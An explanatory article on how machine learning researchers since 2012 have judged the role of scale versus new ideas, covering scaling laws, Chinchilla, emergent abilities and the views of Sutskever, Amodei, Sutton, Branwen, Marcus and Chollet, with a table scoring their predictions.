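# What machine learning researchers said about the importance of scale since 2012, and how it turned out

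## What "scale" means and how a judgment about it can be checked

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by people. Since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet turned the field towards large neural networks, researchers have disagreed about what drives its progress. Some credit scale, meaning the amount of computing power, data and model size used to build or run a system. Others credit new ideas, such as better training methods and network designs, and expect further progress to need more of them. Practitioners, the people who build or study these systems at universities and companies, have made many public judgments on the matter. A forecaster deciding how far to trust these judgments needs a record of how earlier ones turned out, and that record needs clear definitions to be reliable.

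### Compute, data and parameters

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, developers feed it text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have it assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. After each batch of text, the training program works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss, and adjusts the parameter in that direction. A typical run takes hundreds of thousands of these steps. Developers then measure the loss on text the model has not seen. This stage is called pre-training, and it is the first and usually the largest part of the work.

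Three quantities describe the size of a training run. Model size, N, is the number of parameters. Data, D, is the number of tokens the model trains on. Training compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations. C is roughly 6 × N × D, because each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) put the same figure at 3,640 petaFLOPS-days and estimated that an ordinary laptop would need about a year to complete one petaFLOPS-day.

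Developers can also spend computing power after training, while a model works on an answer. This test-time compute counts as scale too, but the formulas below concern training.

### The scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its compute, data or size. The textbook form, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), has two parts:

loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

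L∞ is a floor. Nobody can always guess the next word of a text, so some loss would remain even with unlimited resources. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, named the floor the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss, so that:

reducible loss = A × C^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.05 and a developer multiplies the compute by ten. The new reducible loss is 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, times the old one, a fall of about 11%. The constant A and the starting compute cancel out, so every further tenfold increase lowers the reducible loss by the same 11%. A hundredfold increase lowers it by about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. Even at α = 0.1, halving it takes 1,024 times the resources, and *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) concludes from this figure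 that this way of improving models is unsustainable. The same curve can therefore be cited in favor of building larger models, because the improvement is regular, and in favor of looking for other methods, because each improvement takes so much more compute.

The figure of 0.05 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the network design behind most large language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss fell as a smooth power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Changing the network's shape, by varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40, had only a slight effect on the loss. This is limited evidence for the importance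 of scale, because it concerns the proportions of one design and not designs that nobody had yet tried.

Strictly, the 11% in the worked example describes total loss, because Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss, with no floor. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate a floor for language from the largest models they had. In a family of six open models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found that leaving out the floor changed the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two.

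### How to divide the compute

A fixed amount of compute can be used to train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that, with ten times the compute, developers should train a model about five times larger on only about twice as much data. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data". Developers followed that advice, and by 2021 the largest models were much larger than GPT-3 but were still trained on about 300 billion tokens.

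Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the balance between model size and training data was wrong. They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and used three methods to estimate the best way to divide compute between the two. All three suggested that model size and data should grow in about equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be roughly three times as large.

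They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model and which developers normally reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and read off the loss along the way. A model stopped early on a long schedule has not taken the small final steps, so its loss is higher than it would be in a short run with a schedule planned for its length. Most of the earlier runs were also much smaller, and the curve bends slightly as models grow.

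DeepMind then tested the correction. It had already built Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, and it used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
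| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. The fitted formula of Hoffmann and colleagues makes the reason visible:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With Gopher's numbers, the size term is about 0.05 and the data term about 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from training on too little text. With Chinchilla's numbers, the two terms are 0.08 and 0.16, and the total loss drops from about 1.99 to 1.94. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Developers who want a model that is cheap to run often train a smaller one for much longer.

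Chinchilla's improvement over Gopher is hard to attribute to scale or ideas alone. Chinchilla was trained on more data, which is a form of scale, but it used no more compute, and the gain came from a better understanding of how to divide that compute between model size and data.

Later work supports the same conclusion. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters and varied how hard they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before a run. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 settings per model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. The law describes well-tuned models, and seeing it in small ones takes considerable skill or patience.

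The same researchers give a formula that combines the two exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues into a single exponent for compute, about 0.15. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. That is a much larger percentage than 11%, but the reducible loss is only a small part of the total, so Chinchilla's total loss would fall from 1.94 to about 1.86.

### Why a predictable loss does not predict abilities

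People want to know whether a language model can add, write a working program or pass an exam, but the scaling law predicts only its loss, such as 1.86. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 exam subjects but worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a model's average performance over all text can improve smoothly with scale while a specific ability changes abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, but accuracy was 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion. Someone who had only the small models would have predicted that larger ones would also score near zero. Addition is such a tiny part of all text that a sudden improvement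 in it barely affects the average. The paper compares this to weather, where a seasonal average is much easier to forecast than a particular day.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. Researchers dispute whether these abilities really appear suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps are artifacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and all must be right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time succeeds on about 11% of questions, while one at 95% succeeds on about 60%. But scoring does not explain every case. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites the finding of Du and colleagues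 that some abilities appear only once the loss passes a threshold, and that the threshold remains under smoother scoring.

Forecasters need to know how often performance on tasks improves predictably as the loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, jumped suddenly or got worse. Better prediction methods help somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network that predicts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But the network extrapolates from accuracies already measured for the same model, which falls short of predicting what a model ten times larger will be able to do.

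Pessimists about scale also can't rely on loss alone, because abilities can keep growing as the loss curve flattens. Henighan and colleagues found that image models, after further training to classify pictures, kept getting better at it even when their original loss had nearly reached its floor.

### Four claims that people run together

"Scale matters" can mean at least four things:

1. Scale drove past progress.
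2. More scale will keep bringing gains.
3. Existing methods, made large enough, will solve some stated class of problems. This is the sufficiency claim.
4. The field gives scale too much attention.

The claim that scale drove past progress is about history, and historical data on compute and methods are evidence for or against it. The claims that scale will keep bringing gains and that it will be sufficient are predictions, which only later events can settle. All three can be true or false, whereas the complaint about attention concerns priorities. Lohn and Musser, for instance, worried that if only a few organisations can afford the largest models, markets and opportunities for researchers will narrow. Someone can share that worry and still believe that every larger model will be better than the last.

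The most troublesome confusion is between the claim that scaling will keep improving models and the claim that it is enough to reach human-level AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and people checked, separates the question of whether the current path continues from the question of whether it leads to the right place. Gwern Branwen's essay on the *scaling hypothesis* is a well-known statement of the second claim. It describes intelligence as "just" simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to diverse experience at a large enough scale. Yann LeCun, for years the chief AI scientist at Meta, denied that scale is enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying, "We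 are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). His remark doesn't imply that larger models will stop improving, so a better model next year would not refute it.

### Tests for scoring a claim

We can learn more from a past judgment about scale if it had a date, named an outcome that a stranger could check, and could have turned out wrong. We can also learn more if the outcome depended on scale alone.

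Lohn and Musser's 2022 forecast does well on most of these. The compute used to train the largest models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and they expected growth to fall below that trend within two to three years, "and certainly well before 2026". Because the forecast gives a date and a measured quantity, it could clearly be proved wrong. But it concerns how much compute developers would use, so a slowdown caused by cost or a chip shortage would have confirmed it without showing that compute had stopped helping.

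A claim that no larger model will ever do a certain thing can be checked without a date. One larger model that does it refutes the claim, but failures can never confirm it, because a later model might succeed.

The hardest thing to establish is usually whether scale alone produced a result. The addition figures for GPT-3 come close to isolating the effect of scale, since they compare models of one family that differ mainly in size. That effect is much harder to isolate in reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through long chains of steps before answering. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. If a reasoning model solves a problem that a sceptic had said language models could not solve, the sceptic was wrong about the ability, but a larger model trained in the old way might still have failed.

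In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (2024), Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider the weak version of the hypothesis, that error falls as a power law in compute, falsifiable. They consider the strong version, that new abilities appear as error falls, unfalsifiable because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

Slogans for and against scale can both be defended whatever the evidence. A hypothetical researcher, Marta, says in 2021 that scale is not enough for real understanding, and gives a school physics exam as an example of something larger models will fail. When a larger model passes in 2023, she replies that the exam must have rewarded memory, and that understanding would show in unfamiliar problems. When a model solves those too in 2025, she replies that scale was still not enough, because the developers had added reinforcement learning. Each reply is reasonable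 on its own, but together they leave no result that could have counted against her claim.

Her colleague Tom says in the same year that scale is all you need. When a model fails the exam, he says it was too small, and when a much larger one also fails, he says it had the wrong data. He is as pleased with the 2025 model as Marta is, because he regards reinforcement learning as another way to use compute.

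Marta and Tom could have had a real disagreement. Marta might have said that by the end of 2024, no model trained only to predict the next token, with at most 100 times the compute of GPT-3, would score above 50% on a physics exam kept out of its training data. If Tom had said that at least one would, one of them would have been wrong by the start of 2025.

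## The case that scale is the main driver of progress

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, made an early case for scale in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), the paper that introduced AlexNet. They trained a network of 60 million parameters to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games that also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. A variant of the network won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The researchers wrote that their results "can be improved simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

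This committed them only to a forecast that, on one task, networks like theirs would make fewer errors with more compute and data. They could make that forecast without believing that scale explained the result they already had, and the rest of the paper describes other choices that contributed to it. They replaced the usual response curve of an artificial neuron with a simpler one, which let a small test network learn about six times faster. Without that change, they wrote, they could not have experimented with networks so large. They cropped and mirrored the training pictures to get more of them, and randomly switched off half the neurons in two layers during training, a method called dropout. Without these steps the network overfitted, meaning that it did much better on its training pictures than on new ones. They also chose a convolutional design, which has assumptions about images built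 in, because even ImageNet was too small for a network to learn the task without prior knowledge.

The paper gives separate measurements for several of the choices. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong.

| Change to the network or its training | Fall in top-1 error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 |
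| Normalizing the responses of neighboring neurons | 1.4 |
| Randomly shifting the colors of training pictures | over 1 |
| Overlapping the regions that the network summarizes | 0.4 |

The first row somewhat understates the effect of size, because the smaller network kept some layers at full width. Even so, doubling most of the network helped about as much as one good technique.

### Sutskever's guarantee

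Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's authors, generalized the remark in a 2014 conference talk. A later set of lecture slides credited to him, *Success is the only possible outcome* (Guerzhoy and Zhang, 2018), states the claim that "success is guaranteed" if the network, the labelled training set and the GPU budget are all large enough.

He explained his reasoning in a January 2015 essay, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times a second, so it can fire only about 10 times in the tenth of a second or so that people need to recognize a face or a spoken word. The brain must therefore recognize them in about 10 consecutive steps. A network with 10 layers also performs 10 consecutive steps, so a large one should be able to do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second, provided its connections have the right values.

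One premise is that an artificial neuron can do roughly the work of a real one. Sutskever called this premise plausible but not a scientific fact. He used it again in a 2024 talk, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes it as fanciful. The argument also shows only that good parameter values exist, not that training will find them. Sutskever reported that he could train a network to tell whether a string of 25 or 29 bits contains an odd number of ones, but never succeeded with 31 bits. He conceded that nobody could tell in advance whether training would work on a given problem.

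In the essay, Sutskever was also confident only about tasks with many labelled examples. He found learning without labels "completely mysterious". But GPT-3, the best-known success of scale, later learned from raw, unlabelled text.

He gave three reasons why neural networks had disappointed people since the 1980s: computers were slow, datasets were small, and nobody knew how to train deep networks. He explained the third in a 2015 podcast, transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*. Researchers used to start training with connections that were too weak. If every layer halves the signal, only about a thousandth of it is left after 10 layers, which is too little for training to work. So for years experiments seemed to show that deep networks could not learn. Researchers solved the problem by choosing better starting values, which required no extra compute.

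### Ng's graph and an anonymous researcher

Andrew Ng, who started the Google Brain research team, had come to believe in scale earlier. In *Focus on the Future, Learn From the Past* (Ng, 2024), he recalls that around 2008 Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, advised him to work on inventing algorithms rather than on scale. A graph of experimental results that Adam Coates and Honglak Lee made in his Stanford group persuaded him otherwise, because it showed that a range of models became more accurate as they grew. He presented the graph in 2010 and then made scaling up deep learning the first goal of Google Brain. Google's own slides on the project confirm that it began in 2011 with an emphasis on large amounts of data and computation.

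Ng gave this account after his bet on scale had succeeded, but he had the graph before he made the bet, and it compared larger and smaller versions of the same models. Few statements on either side of this debate are backed by that kind of evidence. Ng claimed only that larger networks would bring significant progress. He adds that his later team at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, found that performance improved along a straight line on logarithmic scales, a forerunner of the scaling laws.

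*Conversation with an AI Researcher* (Kaufman, 2017) records a much stronger claim, made to Jeff Kaufman that July by an unnamed researcher at a large industry laboratory. The researcher thought hardware and data were almost the only constraints on machine learning, and that with the hardware and data of 2017, people in the mid-1950s would have reached the methods of 2017 within 10 to 20 years. The researcher gave the example of backpropagation, the procedure for working out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, which people understood decades before they had computers fast enough to make it useful.

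This claim cannot be tested, because nobody can rerun the 1950s. It is still unusually precise, since it puts the contribution of ideas at one or two decades of work, out of the roughly six that passed. The researcher also disputed the common view that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was a sudden leap. A company had seen promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than any university could. That explains the timing, but engineers do not count as scale, because part of their work is finding better methods.

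The researcher's one testable prediction was that neglected areas of research would catch up quickly once hardware improved. The researcher therefore saw little point in trying to steer the field more than a few years ahead. Kaufman knew the researcher socially and thought this view was closer to a random draw from the profession than the views of the people he usually interviewed, though it is still one person's view.

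### Amodei's "big blob of compute"

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, wrote a memo called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" while he was at OpenAI. He described it in February 2026 in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He dates the memo to 2017 but also remembers that GPT-1, released in 2018, had just come out, so the year is uncertain.

The memo's thesis, as he retells it, was that clever techniques do not matter very much and only a few things do. He thinks he listed seven:

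- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep driving improvement as training grows
- normalization and conditioning, two items that keep the numbers in the calculation stable

Compute, quantity of data and length of training are the items on the list that concern scale. The others are largely matters of method, and they cover a lot of research. AlexNet's simpler neurons and Sutskever's starting values belong under numerical stability. The choice of objective includes the step from predicting text to reinforcement learning, which reasoning models depend on. Someone who believes that progress comes from new ideas could accept the whole list and dispute only the word "cleverness".

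In Amodei's account of the history of language models, the breadth of data seems as important as the amount. GPT-1 was trained on fiction and did not generalize well to other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of web pages, and it began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a plausible price. He says reinforcement learning is now following the same course. Scores rise steadily with the logarithm of training time, first on mathematics contests and then on a wider range of tasks.

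Dario Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that he still holds the hypothesis he held in 2017, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that he is not rewriting history. But he also said that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave the idea about a 50% chance, which is less confidence than his retelling suggests. His 2026 claims are stronger. He puts 90% on AI amounting to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and expects models to handle software engineering from start to finish within one or two. Most of his remaining doubt concerns work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel. His spending shows some doubt about timing too. Fortune (2026) reports that he buys computing capacity more cautiously than his rivals because even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company.

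### "The Bitter Lesson"

The most cited argument for this side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin".

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton used four cases to argue that building human knowledge into a system helps at first but then stops helping, and that methods able to use more computation overtake it. In chess, many researchers tried to program in a master's understanding of the game, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of possible moves. In Go, researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, but success came from combining search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition,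 systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical models, which later lost to deep learning. In computer vision, researchers designed detectors for edges and shapes by hand until networks that learned their own replaced them.

Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computing. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys about 2.8 times as much computation by the end of a three-year project, and a clever piece of built-in knowledge may well help more than that. After 20 years the budget buys about 1,000 times as much, and the built-in knowledge no longer matters. Because researchers plan for the length of a project, they keep building in knowledge even though it is the wrong choice for the field.

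Sutton's explanation fits the decades before 2012 better than the years since. Lohn and Musser's figure of a doubling every 3.4 months means the compute used to train the largest models grew more than elevenfold a year. If the price of compute halves every two years, a fixed budget buys only about 1.4 times as much each year. Most of the rest of the growth came from developers buying more chips and running them longer. Budgets can stop growing even while prices keep falling, so Sutton's argument doesn't show that compute will keep growing at the recent pace.

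Sutton argued for general methods, though his essay is often cited for the claim that size alone is enough. Enlarging a program of hand-written rules gains little, because such a program cannot turn computation into better performance. He named search and learning as the two methods that can, and urged researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the complexity of the world. Researchers still need ideas to find such methods, so Sutton could criticize language models in 2025 without contradicting himself.

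According to the encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson*, a later study of reinforcement learning found that general techniques for keeping training stable did significantly better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This supports Sutton's argument for general methods more than the case for scale, because the general techniques did better as a result of their design.

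### After GPT-3

GPT-3 turned a minority opinion into a public argument. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and not a practitioner, made the fullest case in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which dates from May 2020. Branwen's strong hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that can grow uniformly, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will follow. The weak hypothesis, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, holds that researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of a mind, and that each part can then grow. (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin use the same two labels for different claims.)

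The essay also explains how predicting text could lead to reasoning. Branwen measures a model's loss in bits per character. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common reduces this to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to between 3 and 4. At about 2 bits, the sentences start to make sense. People score about 0.7. A model gains nearly all the abilities that seem intelligent while removing the last few tenths of a bit, because mistakes of reasoning affect so few characters. Always picking the right pronoun for someone called Janelle, rather than guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. To predict as well as a person, then, a model would have to keep track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream and what each speaker knows.

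Branwen had never found this argument convincing on its own. It shows what a model with a low enough loss would have to be able to do, but not whether any affordable model could reach that loss. The training text might run out first, or the model design might stop improving with size. GPT-3's results changed Branwen's mind. Earlier large models had suggested that the gains from scale were starting to level off, and GPT-3 showed that they were not. Branwen also admitted to knowing of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction that these abilities would appear at GPT-3's size.

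In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single network that could play video games, describe pictures and control a robot arm. Nando de Freitas, a researcher there, wrote on social media that the game was over and that everything now came down to scale. He counted better memory and greater efficiency among the scaling problems still to solve, so he used "scale" broadly enough to include a good deal of research. The obvious test was to build a much larger Gato, but this never happened. According to Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in 2022 with later notes, Google turned DeepMind towards building a rival to ChatGPT, and the work on Gato ended.

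Researchers at AI laboratories now tend to add more conditions to the claim that scale is the main driver of progress. Sutskever told a Stanford audience in April 2023 that much past progress had come from scaling but that "things will change a little bit" (Stanford eCorner, *The Future of Deep Learning*). In 2025 Interconnects, whose author works at an AI laboratory, argued that Sutskever had understood deep learning better in 2015 than many people did ten years later. It added that such progress is not automatic and continues because people push very hard to find the next improvement.

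In September 2026, Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* asked three researchers what the technical reason would be if there were no superintelligence by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra suggested that models might become extremely good at whatever developers train and test them on without generalizing beyond it, but he thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, pointed to a cycle in which each new model amazes people and then seems dumb after a month, because its weakest skills hold back the rest. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten said the answer depends on how far the present recipe is from the best learner that could run on a chip. By "recipe" he meant transformers plus reinforcement learning, whereas Branwen's essay six years earlier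 had been about a model that only predicted text.

### Whether the successes show that scale caused them

Much of the case rests on lists of breakthroughs. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* gives a typical one. Google's 2005 breakthrough in translation used a variant of an algorithm published 17 years earlier, and text that Google had gathered that same year. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, used a variant of a 20-year-old algorithm and a year-old collection of documents. GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition network, used a variant of a 25-year-old design. On this reading, the algorithms already existed, and the breakthroughs came when new data became available.

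The word "variant" is broad. AlexNet was a variant of the same 25-year-old design, but it could not have been trained without several newer techniques. Methods and computing power improved over the same years, so almost any breakthrough will have had better methods and more computing power than earlier attempts.

Such a list also leaves out the failures. To learn whether large bets pay off, one would need to know how many of them people made, how many succeeded, and how the rate compares with that of bets on new methods. Nobody seems to have counted. Failed projects are hard to find, but some are on record:

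- Neural architecture search uses large amounts of compute to design networks automatically, without relying on human experts. It looks like just what Sutton recommended. Branwen was once very interested in it and now calls the work a waste of compute next to simply enlarging a standard model.
- Gopher did worse than the much smaller Chinchilla.
- AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, used about half as much training compute as GPT-3 by the estimate Branwen cites. It became superhuman at Go and learned nothing else.

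AlphaGo Zero is the most informative of these examples because it was so successful. Two systems trained with compute of the same order of magnitude had very different ranges of ability, mainly because one trained on a broader range of data. That fits Amodei's list of seven factors better than it fits a claim about compute alone.

People also select in hindsight when they choose whom to credit. Branwen wrote that the decade's progress was easy to predict for anyone who listened to the right people, and named Sutskever, Amodei and the roboticist Hans Moravec among them. Moravec had written in 1998 that progress would speed up as computers grew cheaper. But a reader in 1998 had no way to tell him apart from other confident researchers whose predictions failed. Branwen also dismissed AI researchers' forecasts in general as lacking a coherent model, although most of the people the essay praises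 were AI researchers.

A survey of a whole field is less likely to include only the triumphs, though conferences seldom publish failures. *Bitter lesson* describes a study that found "a strong adherence" to Sutton's principles in 20 years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. The best evidence for scale is still the kind Ng had in 2010, from experiments in which researchers change a model's size and little else. These experiments show convincingly that size helps, but they can't show that it was the main cause of progress, because they don't compare its effect with that of better methods.

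### How the statements score

Few of these statements were specific enough for later events to prove them wrong.

| Statement | What a stranger could check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet remark (2012) | Whether image recognition improves with more compute and data | Right, though designs changed too |
| Sutskever, guaranteed success (2014) | Nothing, since any failure can mean "not large enough" | Too vague |
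| Sutskever, tenth-of-a-second tasks (2015) | Whether 10-layer networks match people at fast perception | Checkable, but with no deadline |
| Ng's bet (2010–11) | Whether larger networks do better at perception and language | Right |
| Unnamed researcher (2017) | Whether neglected areas catch up as hardware improves | Main claim untestable |
| Amodei's memo (about 2017) | Little, since the list includes methods | Too vague; the 2026 forecasts are still open |
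| Sutton (2019) | Which kind of method wins in the long run | No deadline |
| Branwen (2020) | Whether a named test falls by a stated model size | Checkable, but with no passing mark |
| De Freitas (2022) | Nothing specific | Too vague |

The AlexNet forecast came true quickly. By January 2015, according to Sutskever, the best image-recognition networks had 20 to 25 convolutional layers, compared with AlexNet's five. Faster GPUs made these deeper networks practical, but the progress did not come "simply by waiting", because people also had to learn how to train them.

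The test Branwen named was WinoGrande, a set of questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. Branwen expected models to solve it by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters, and thought it useful to build models with trillions. Two years later, after Chinchilla, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* still expressed confidence in scale but predicted that parameter counts would stop rising in dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

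That second essay is the best source on this side for checking predictions against results, because it made many predictions for the following two years and Branwen, who wrote it, later graded them. Branwen rated the prediction that deep learning would take over the analysis of ordinary tables of data "largely true". Branwen considered the most important mistake to be the prediction that large companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

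Two of Branwen's predictions were that scale alone would remove a known weakness. The first was that the largest vision models would handle adversarial examples without special research. These are pictures altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but a network gets them wrong. In 2025 Branwen marked this prediction "not yet proven". Adversarial examples are also relevant to Sutskever's argument, since people recognize such pictures at a glance. The second prediction was that models would learn continually, without forgetting, once developers trained them on a constant stream of new data. Branwen later wrote that research on scaling strongly supports this but that nobody yet uses it in practice.

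## The case that progress depends on new ideas

Researchers who think that progress depends on new ideas reject the claim that scale is sufficient. The strong version of their view is that current methods lack something that no increase in size can supply. The moderate version is that scale is necessary, but progress also needs a few breakthroughs.

### Generalizing beyond the training examples

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, wrote the best-known statement of the strong version in *Deep Learning* (2018), which listed ten limits of many-layered neural networks. Among other things, he argued that they needed too much data, had no natural way to represent the nested structure of sentences, and could not tell causes from correlations. They also failed when a task changed slightly. For example, sixteen question-answering networks averaged 75% on a reading test, but their average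 fell to 36% when researchers inserted distracting sentences into the passages.

Marcus traced many of these failures to neural networks' difficulty in generalizing beyond the kinds of examples they were trained on, which he illustrated with an experiment from 1997. He trained small networks to copy a number, written in binary digits, from input to output. All the training examples were even numbers, which end in 0. The networks learned to copy those numbers and some even numbers they had not seen, but they failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111), a network output 14 (1110), because the last output digit had always been 0 during training. A person shown the same examples would guess that the rule was to copy the number. Marcus also tried adding units and layers, but neither helped.

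He reasoned that networks can handle only cases close to their training data, which are always finite, while the world keeps producing cases unlike them. He concluded that general intelligence would require other tools as well. He favored a hybrid that uses a network for perception and a symbolic system for reasoning. A symbolic system works with explicit variables and rules, so the rule "output = x" applies to 15 as easily as to 14.

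Marcus granted that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique. Supporters of scale can reply that developers can enlarge the training set until few of the cases people care about fall outside it. For example, a network can copy odd numbers if its training set includes them. Marcus knew that developers could alter existing examples to get more of them, but thought this more useful for pictures than for language. Language models were later trained on so much text that most questions resemble something in it. This may avoid the problem of extrapolation without solving it, but the difference may not matter to someone forecasting which tasks a model will do.

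Marcus's list is hard to score because nine of its ten headings contain the words "thus far". They describe the networks of 2018, so a better network in 2023 does not contradict them. He made a riskier judgment about networks that learn without labels, for example by predicting the next frame of a video. He called this approach useful but saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference, interpretability or debuggability". Language models learn in the same way, from text instead of video, and they now draw open-ended inferences far better than any system of 2018. Marcus misjudged the potential for open-ended inference in an idea he had already considered, but his doubts about interpretability and debuggability have held up better.

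Marcus also proposed four kinds of test: open-ended questions about any video, school science, games in which learning one helps with another, and a robot that assembles furniture from instructions. A plain neural network that passed all four would have been evidence against his view, but it is unclear which networks count as plain. In Noema's *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus argued that a model that learns to manipulate symbols can still be a hybrid, because how a system arises is separate from how it works. By that standard, a language model that learned to write and run programs could be evidence for hybrids, even if it learned to do so through more compute. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus still argue against the "scaling is all you need" hypothesis. They also call the neuro-symbolic approach a "broad church", and a broader definition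 leaves fewer successes that fall outside it.

### Learning from little data

François Chollet, then at Google, objected in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the field was measuring skill at tasks. He argued that such skill is poor evidence of a machine's intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program may have no such ability, and its play may instead reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

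François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how unfamiliar the tasks are. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level of skill at chess, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, and a model that improves only because it trained on ten times as much data has not become more intelligent.

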